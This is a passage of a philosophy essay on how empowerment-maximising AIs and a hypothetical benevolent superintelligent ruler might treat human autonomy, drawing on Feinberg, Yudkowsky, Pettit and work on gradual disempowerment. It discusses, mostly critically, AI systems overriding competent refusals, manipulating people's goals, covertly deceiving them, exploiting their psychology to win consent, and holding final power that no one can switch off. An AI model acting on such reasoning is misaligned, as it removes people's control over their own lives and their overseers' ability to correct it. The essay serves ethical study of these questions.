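Heitzig and Potham's robot would do better with Irena, because being married to Paul can count as a goal she has attained. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to obey an irreversible order eventually, since otherwise the person could never attain what she ordered. But the robot would obey because her power over her goals depends on its obedience. If it calculated that it did not, it would have no other reason to let her marry.

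### Repairs and what they cost

One repair is to give more weight to the goals a person is likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could start out ignorant of her goals and gradually learn them. The switches would then be worth little, and Irena's marriage a great deal. But a robot that guesses wrongly may block what she really wants, as in the grid, which is the danger the method was meant to avoid. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the system protects a person's future options more strongly the less certain it is about her preferences. This is sensible if the AI can tell when it is uncertain, but an overconfident one would stop protecting her options while she still needed them.

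The AI can also change people's goals. Steven Byrnes's essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that it is very hard to find a principled line between changing someone's goals through good advice and changing them through manipulation. An AI that scores well when people reach their goals could give them easier goals. Even perfect knowledge of C's goals would not have protected him, because if he wanted both to live and to keep his foot, the AI might still have decided for him which mattered more.

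Another approach is to limit what the AI may do. Heitzig and Potham recommend "soft" maximisation, in which the robot usually but not always takes the action that scores best, in case the measure is wrong. In their 2026 version, a setting controls how strongly the robot favours higher scores. At a setting of 1, an action worth one extra bit of long-term power is twice as likely as the alternative, and at 5 it is 32 times as likely. This lowers the chance that the robot overrides a person, but doesn't give that person a right not to be overridden.

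They also mention using power as a constraint, so that the robot could pursue another aim as long as human power did not fall. This removes the incentive to force new options on people. But if the constraint applied to each person, the robot could not help Irena marry when the marriage would leave her with fewer options. A ban on force and deception would protect both C and Irena better, but without exceptions it would also stop a robot from pulling Mill's man back from the bridge.

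Heitzig and Potham's measure adds up power across a population in a way that gives special protection to people who have very little. In the 2025 version, nothing the robot gives one person can make up for taking away another's last choice between two options. This protection is a little like a right, but people get it because they have few options, not because they have refused something. Someone with thousands of options could lose one if a neighbour with equally many gained at least two, and that option might be refusing an operation.

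Adding "avoid the operation" to the list of goals would not help much. The 2026 paper's neutrality axiom makes a person's power depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on which goals they are. Avoiding the operation would therefore count for no more than visiting Peru, and enough other goals could outweigh it.

The remaining fix is to require consent. The AI could still use empowerment to notice obstacles and suggest ways around them, but it would need a person's permission before changing anything in her personal domain. In the grid with the locked door, the robot would ask before using the key, since the person might have locked the door herself. If Gareth had chosen a setting that made him write his own first drafts, the AI would leave it on, even though switching it off would give him another option.

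Requiring consent has drawbacks too. Constant requests for permission would be tiring, so people would need to be able to give general permission for small things and withdraw it later. The AI would have to judge whether consent was voluntary, and if it were still rewarded for every option it opened, it would be rewarded for talking people into agreeing. It is safer to reward it for presenting the choice fairly than for getting a yes. Irena also can't consent for Paul or her neighbours, so the bystanders Yang and colleagues discuss would need separate protection. Finally, some people will refuse options that would have served them well. Anyone who accepts Feinberg's account of the right has to accept that, as the court did when it let C keep his foot.

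## A benevolent superintelligent ruler: which autonomy should it defer to?

Suppose a superintelligent AI holds final power over society, and nobody can switch it off the way a user can switch off an AI assistant. It wants people to live well, and it predicts what will be good for them better than they can. When should it let a person's decision stand even though it judges her mistaken?

A benevolent superintelligent ruler would know people's interests better than they do. This would defeat the most common argument for leaving people alone, Mill's point that adults usually know their own interests better than officials do. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by wise guardians partly because no group of people has ever had the necessary knowledge and virtue. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence might appear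 to meet the knowledge requirement.

Mill's argument from practice still applies, since people strengthen their judgement only by using it. But the ruler could weigh the value of the practice against the harm from each mistake, and it would sometimes find that the harm is greater. The remaining argument for deferring is Feinberg's claim that a person's life belongs to her, whoever knows best. He wrote about legislatures and never discussed a ruler of this kind, so applying the claim to one extends his view.

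### What people decide and what they would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should serve people's "volition" rather than their decisions. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

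For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a firm wish held by 10 per cent of people might block a muddled preference held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also suggested that preventing an outcome should take less agreement than steering people towards one. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later summary, recommends the plan only to people who are extremely confident they can give an AI complicated goals.

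Nick Bostrom discussed the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Time to think about ASI constitutions* explains that the proposal's central idea is to avoid giving the AI a fixed set of goals or values. For the same reason, the proposal contains no fixed rights. Yudkowsky admits that if four-fifths of humanity turned out to have selfish volitions, they might vote to disenfranchise the other fifth. He still refuses to include a bill of rights, because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that the system people eventually chose would have a bill of rights. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome.

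In Feinberg's terms, this design gives Fred no right to decide. The AI would treat his refusal as evidence about his volition, which better evidence could outweigh. It might respect everyone's sovereignty, but only if it predicted that people would want it to.

Yudkowsky explored another concern about self-government in Fun Theory, a series of posts he finished in January 2009. One of them, *Amputation of Destiny*, criticises the Culture, a fictional society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Superintelligent Minds run everything there and give humans what they ask for, and the humans live in comfort for about four hundred years. The post mainly objects that the humans are no longer the main characters in their own story, and would not be even if the Minds never meddled. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) raises a similar worry. *David Udell's Shortform* summarises its premise as a world in which machines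 are better than people at leisure as well as work. Nobody there needs to study, because a benevolent machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads. People in both worlds may have all their rights, but they have little autonomy as an actual condition.

### Four policies

Feinberg's distinctions suggest four policies for a ruling superintelligence, though he proposed none of them.

The ruler could defer to people in proportion to their capacity. Suppose that, on an invented scale, most adults score between 80 and 140 and the ruler scores 10,000. If the ruler weighs its own capacity against theirs, an adult who scores 100 and disagrees with it gets 100 out of 10,100 of the say, or about 1 per cent. If it compares people only with one another, the most capable get the most freedom, and a climber who scores 130 may climb a mountain that is closed to one who scores 90.

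The ruler could protect autonomy as actual condition by trying to keep people in charge of their own lives over the long run. It would then override a single choice whenever doing so left the person governing herself better afterwards. Young defends paternalism on the same grounds.

The ruler could respect the sovereign right of everyone whose capacity for autonomy is above a fixed human threshold. The threshold would stay low however capable the AI became, which answers Wikler's worry that it could move. A person's voluntary choices within her own domain would be final. The ruler could practise only soft paternalism, interfering only when a choice was not voluntary or to find out whether it was.

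Or the ruler could combine these policies. It would treat the right as a limit on its means, and promote capacity and condition only with the person's consent. For example, it could offer a man a course in managing money, but could not enrol him without his consent.

### A pill, a mountain and a tired woman

Beatriz is 45 and has a disease that will kill her within a year. One pill would cure it without side effects. She understands this, has thought about it for months, and refuses because she does not want to owe her life to the ruler. Tomas wants to climb a peak on which one climber in twenty dies. Wen finds choosing exhausting and asks the ruler to make all her decisions, from what to eat for breakfast to whom to marry.

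A ruler that deferred to people in proportion to their capacity, measured against its own, would force Beatriz to take the pill and keep Tomas off the mountain. It would readily accept Wen's request, which would change little because the ruler already gave her decisions almost no weight.

A ruler that protected the condition of autonomy would probably force the pill on Beatriz too, because one violation would give her perhaps forty more years of running her own life. Tomas's case is less clear. If he can expect forty more years, a 5 per cent risk of death shortens that by two years on average. Being stopped might be a greater loss than that if he has organised his life around this climb for a decade, and a smaller one if he thought of it last week. The ruler would have to judge how much the climb is worth to him, which Feinberg thought outsiders should leave to the person. It would refuse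 Wen, and might even make her choose her own breakfast, much as a teacher makes a child do her own sums.

If the ruler respected the right, it would examine Beatriz's refusal very carefully, because death is irrevocable, and then accept it. It would do the same for Tomas. Wen may hand over her decisions, but she can't require the ruler to accept them. If she wanted to give up the power to take them back, that would be close to signing a slavery contract.

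The combined policy leaves the final decision with the same people but requires the ruler to do more. Since Beatriz objects to being indebted to the ruler, it could publish the recipe and let human doctors make the pill. It could offer Tomas training that would reduce the risk from 5 per cent to 3, but let him go now if he preferred. It could plan Wen's meals and fill in her tax forms, offer to help her practise making larger decisions, and let her take back any decision at any time.

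| Policy | Beatriz refuses the cure | Tomas wants to climb | Wen hands over her decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer in proportion to capacity | Forces the cure | Stops him | Agrees |
| Protect the condition | Probably forces the cure | Depends on what the climb means to his life | Refuses, and may make her choose |
| Respect the right | Checks that the refusal is voluntary, then accepts it | Checks that the choice is voluntary, then lets him go | May agree or decline |
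| Combine them | Accepts the refusal, after looking for a cure she would take | Lets him go, after offering training | Agrees, but she can take any decision back |

The combined policy treats all three people best because it helps them without taking over. It also lets Beatriz die if she finds no version of the cure acceptable. And it depends on voluntary choice and consent, which are much harder to apply when one party is vastly more intelligent than the other.

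### When every choice looks ignorant

Feinberg would let a policeman hold back a pedestrian who wrongly thinks a bridge is safe, if the policeman is almost certain of the facts. A ruling superintelligence would be almost certain of many facts. Tomas does not know that a ledge will give way under him, and a couple planning their wedding do not know that they will be miserable by their third anniversary. If ignorance of any serious consequence made a choice involuntary, the ruler could stop nearly everyone on soft paternalist grounds alone.

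The obvious remedy for this extension of Feinberg's theory is to let ignorance justify only giving information. Yudkowsky lists several ways of helping Fred: telling him to ask for box B, opening both boxes so that he can look, handing him box B, destroying box A with a flamethrower, secretly moving the diamond into box A, or letting him make his own mistake. Only the first two correct his ignorance and still leave the choice to him. So the ruler should tell Tomas about the ledge. If there is no time to tell him first, it may hold him just long enough to do so, as Mill's officer could.

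Yudkowsky accepts this rule for human beings but not for superintelligences. If Fred tells a friend that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him, because humans are bad at predicting one another's volitions and too eager to run one another's lives. But suppose a genie explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, Fred indignantly tells it to stop talking and obey, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred with such a genie and shooting him.

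The example is persuasive, but in it the genie does the dangerous thing itself. It could decline to grant a fatal wish without preventing Fred from doing anything he could do on his own. Beatriz and Tomas, by contrast, want the ruler to leave them alone. This difference matters less if the ruler controls every rope, road and pharmacy, because then its refusal to help is as effective as a ban. Such a ruler would have to keep ordinary tools available to people whose plans it thinks foolish.

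Some people will not believe the ruler. If it treated them as Feinberg would treat a pedestrian who disbelieves the warning, anyone who distrusted it could lose the right to decide. The English courts have a safer rule. A patient who understands what her doctors tell her keeps her right to decide even if she thinks they are wrong. This rule would let people disagree with the ruler without losing their freedom, although some will die because they stubbornly refuse to believe it.

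Other facts may be too difficult for anyone to follow. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to her as she is now. She would readily agree with the explanation at a short distance but find it incomprehensible at a long one. If the ruler can tell Beatriz only that she will regret her choice for reasons she could never understand, she can treat this like a surgeon's warning, as testimony from someone with a good record. It may well change her mind, but it should not count as proof that her choice was never really hers, because by that standard no human being would ever make a voluntary choice again.

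### Consent to a perfect persuader

If the ruler may use only words, it has a strong reason to become very persuasive. Suppose it knows when Beatriz is loneliest, which memory of her daughter to mention, and which of many facts will move her. Without telling her anything false, it persuades her by morning to ask for the pill.

Feinberg's account of voluntariness excludes manipulation, but his examples, such as subliminal and post-hypnotic suggestion, bypass a person's reasoning, whereas the ruler has used that person's reasoning to influence her. His 1983 article allows techniques that alter what a person is able to choose if she freely consents to them beforehand, but this does not help when the technique itself produces the consent.

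One test of her agreement is whether the ruler could have persuaded her to refuse if it had wanted that. Suppose it could have led 99 out of 100 people in her position to accept the pill, or 99 out of 100 to refuse it, by choosing which true facts to present. Her agreement then shows what the ruler wanted and almost nothing about her. If instead it gives all 100 the same plain statement, and 60 accept while 40 refuse, the difference must come from the people themselves.

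A ruler that took consent seriously would therefore publish the facts in a standard form that people outside its control could inspect. A standard form doesn't suit everyone, since some people need pictures, a slower pace or an example from their own lives. The ruler could adapt its explanation until Beatriz was able to repeat the facts in her own words, and then stop. If it kept adapting the explanation until she agreed, it would be exploiting how her mind works to overcome her refusal.

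Yudkowsky would have the system say much less. He guesses that an AI acting on people's volition would hurt them by arguing with them, or even by displaying its reasoning. He thinks people should invent their own philosophies, since otherwise they might know no way to answer a question except to ask the machine. He wants it to "shut up and help". This advice makes sense for questions of value, such as whether a summit is worth a 5 per cent risk of death. It makes much less sense for ledges and pills, because a ruler that silently acts on its predictions gives people no chance to object. Staying silent on the first kind of question and speaking up on the second is a rough rule, but it is better than constant advice or complete silence.

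### Help that leaves nothing to decide

A ruler can also take control away from people without overruling or persuading them. *Free to Optimize*, another of the Fun Theory posts, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is for someone to make at least a million dollars. It predicts that she will make $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. She seems to have earned 99.975 per cent of the money. But her work made no difference to the total, because if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million.

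The post compares this with an AI that gives her a million dollars whatever she does. If she then earns $999,750, she has $1,999,750, because each dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total. The second AI gives her far more help and also leaves her more in control, because the first in effect taxes everything she earns below a million at 100 per cent.

If the ruler secretly stationed a drone under the cliff to catch Tomas, he would come home wrongly believing that he had risked his life. The ruler would not have used force against him, but it would have replaced the dangerous climb he chose with a safe one and deceived him about it. On Feinberg's thick description, what Tomas actually did would not have been voluntary. An openly advertised rescue beacon, which Tomas could carry or leave at home, would save many climbers and still leave the decision to him.

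*Free to Optimize* suggests that the least harmful way to help people may be to give the world better background rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. People would treat these rules as they treat gravity, which they study to build better aeroplanes instead of begging it to spare the ones they have. Under such a ruler, diseases might be easy to cure and food easy to grow, but nobody would rearrange events for a particular person's benefit.

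This is a good way to protect the condition of autonomy, though it doesn't make the ruler neutral. Suppose the ruler supplies free electricity to cities but not to mountain villages. Within a generation the villages may be empty, even though it never told anyone where to live. Every set of rules makes some lives easier than others, so a ruler shapes people's options even when it leaves them alone. The right over one's own life doesn't entitle anyone to a particular set of rules, which makes it more important who chooses them.

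### Freedom by permission

Suppose the ruler follows the combined policy perfectly. It chooses fair rules, informs people honestly and never overrides a voluntary choice. Are the people under it sovereign, or do they only have local autonomy, which the ruler could take back?

Morally, the ruler did not grant Beatriz her right over her own life and cannot take it away. She is like Peru, one of Feinberg's examples of a sovereign nation, which keeps its sovereignty even if a stronger country could invade it. In practice, however, she decides about her own life only as long as the ruler allows it, which makes her position more like that of Wales under the British state.

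The political philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the ruler dominates her. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains that, on Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning without her control. Pettit compares the dominated person to a horse that is not free even when its rider lets it go wherever it likes, because the rider still holds the reins. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes freedom in this sense as "simultaneously more and less than interference". A person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with her, and she can remain free under a law that restricts her if she shares control over those who make it.

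Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to superintelligence. According to Luck, Sparrow argues that a government avoids dominating its citizens partly because they could overthrow it if it stopped listening to them. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so even one that always asked people what they wanted would be their master. People also could not look it in the eye as equals, which is Pettit's everyday test for whether one person dominates another.

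Luck replies that the same argument would give us reason to hope there is no God, since God could also interfere with us and we could not depose him. People who would welcome a good God must therefore reject one of the argument's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want complete freedom, and imagines two futures in which humans, corrupted by luxury, plan to attack other civilisations before they become a threat. In one, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can stop them and does. The second future is clearly better, so we should want as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

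The humans in the example are about to kill others, and personal sovereignty never included a right to do that. The example therefore gives us a reason to want somebody able to prevent massacres, but not a ruler that could force a pill on Beatriz. Luck adds that interference must be worth the loss of freedom, and is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

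Perhaps the builders could make the AI unable to override a competent refusal. Sparrow doubts that an AI with such built-in limits would be an agent or genuinely intelligent. Luck answers that a decent adult is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and is still an agent. Luck's answer is convincing, and people's safety does not depend on the ruler being an agent. But on Pettit's view, a limit makes people free only if they control it. If the company that built the AI could rewrite the limit, the company would be their master instead.

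Rost argues that people cannot control what they cannot judge, and compares a superintelligence with a central bank. Legislators may not follow all of a bank's reasoning, but they can see whether it meets its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them, so when one check is weak the others still work. With an AI far abler than its overseers, all the checks weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the AI does. Rost is discussing a much milder arrangement than rule by a superintelligence. The AI has a limited mandate, humans can suspend or dissolve its role, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Even so, the arrangement fails four of six tests of good government. Rost thinks better institutions could fix two of the failures. The other two, domination and the AI's inability to justify its decisions in terms citizens can assess, would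 require new political theory.

Under the law of trustees, a trustee can have legitimate authority over people who did not choose her, provided that she acts in their interest. Rost calls this the most hospitable theory for an AI with a governing role, but notes that it requires people to be able to revoke the arrangement. By definition, people cannot revoke the authority of a ruler with final power, so the theory does not justify such a ruler.

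If the ruler wants people to be sovereign, it has a reason to stop ruling them. It could give human institutions the means to switch it off and stay on as an adviser. But the people who controlled the switch might use the AI against everyone else and rule far less benevolently than it had, so it would have to spread that control widely before giving up its own power.

### Losing control together

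People might also lose control of their society without any person or AI taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and changes in one institution speed up changes in the others.

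Kulveit and colleagues' argument exposes a gap in Feinberg's theory, though they were not writing about him. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 voters, 9,900 grow tired of local politics, as Wen has grown tired of choosing, and one after another ask the ruler to vote on their behalf. Each does so voluntarily and can withdraw the permission at any time. The 100 who still vote for themselves no longer decide anything. The ruler has not violated anyone's personal sovereignty, so neither the rights-based policy nor the combined policy gives it a reason to refuse.

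The gap exists because voting lies outside the personal domain. A voter helps decide what happens to everybody, so the town needs a second kind of sovereignty, which its people hold together. Feinberg uses nations to explain the sovereignty of persons, but his comparison also helps explain the town's. In his example, Canada's parliament votes to dissolve the country, which is different from Canadians ceasing to turn up, one at a time, until no country is left. A town that wanted the ruler to govern it should likewise have to decide this openly and for a limited period, and keep enough people in practice at governing to be able to change its mind.

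Yudkowsky wanted to keep humanity in charge of its own destiny. In his proposal, the AI acts on people's predicted wishes only until they are wise enough for their actual votes to match their volitions. Their votes would then decide. He counts it as an advantage that people never hand their future to an "external god". But even an accurate prediction of how people would vote if they were wiser is not a vote. And since the AI would determine when people had become wise enough, it could postpone their vote indefinitely. Mill's exception for societies he thought immature carried the same danger.

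Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, once people have tested the AIs thoroughly and have strong evidence that their motives are good. Voters already hand power to representatives. Most future minds may also be digital, and in that case keeping all political power in human hands would exclude nearly everyone affected. As a compromise, humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

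The comparison with representatives fails in an important respect, because voters can dismiss a representative at the next election. The compromise is very generous, but if humans could not defend the solar system against the AIs, they would hold it as a privilege the AIs could revoke. The argument about digital minds is stronger. If such minds can suffer and make their own choices, then humans who governed them without giving them a say would be ruling others, which they could not defend as self-government. That is a good reason for humans to share collective power, but it doesn't justify giving anyone, human or digital, authority over Beatriz's body.

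### When the stakes are high enough

A welfarist, who thinks only well-being ultimately matters, will ask why the ruler should defer at all when the stakes are high. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If AIs governed those minds better than humans would, handing over power might greatly benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a say. Preventing a war that would wipe out a continent would surely justify taking away one person's vote.

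This argument concerns decisions that affect other people, where Feinberg also allows restrictions. Beatriz's refusal endangers nobody else, so to show that the ruler may cure her by force, the welfarist must argue instead that she will lose forty good years because of one bad decision. Tomas's case looks worse when many people make the same choice. If 10,000 climbers take a 5 per cent risk of death, about 500 will probably die, and the ruler could prevent those deaths by closing the mountain.

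*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) would answer that no reward can adequately compensate for the harm of losing autonomy. That may be true of someone who loses all control over her life, but it is too strong here, because Beatriz would still run the rest of her life after one forced pill. People also often trade away some of their freedom, for instance when they join an army or a monastery, and Feinberg says that this can be quite rational. His own claim, which is more modest and easier to defend, is that the exchange may be a good one but it is for Beatriz to decide whether to make it.

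Someone who would rather balance Beatriz's right against her good, as Arneson does, can still have a reason to reject an exception for high stakes. A doctor who overrules a patient has to defend the decision in court, but the ruler would estimate the stakes itself, and nobody could check its estimate. Almost any choice may look momentous to a mind that sees decades ahead, since a different breakfast could lead to a different career. Judging the ruler by its record, as people judge a central bank, might not work. Rost argues that a superintelligence could shape the measures by which people judged it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people value. If Beatriz's right gave way whenever the ruler privately found the stakes high enough, she would find it hard to distinguish from no right at all. This reply would lose its force if people could check the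 ruler, whereas Feinberg's would not.

People who fear their own mistakes could still ask for protection in advance, much as Marijke asked for treatment. Climbers could ask the ruler to block any climb with more than a 1 per cent risk of death until they have repeated their request to climb for three months. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 climbers choose this protection and half of those give up the climb while they wait. Then 4,000 fewer people go up the mountain, and the ruler has prevented about 200 of the 500 deaths with the climbers' permission. A welfarist will say that it should have prevented the other 300 deaths as well, and Feinberg can answer only that those lives belonged to the climbers.
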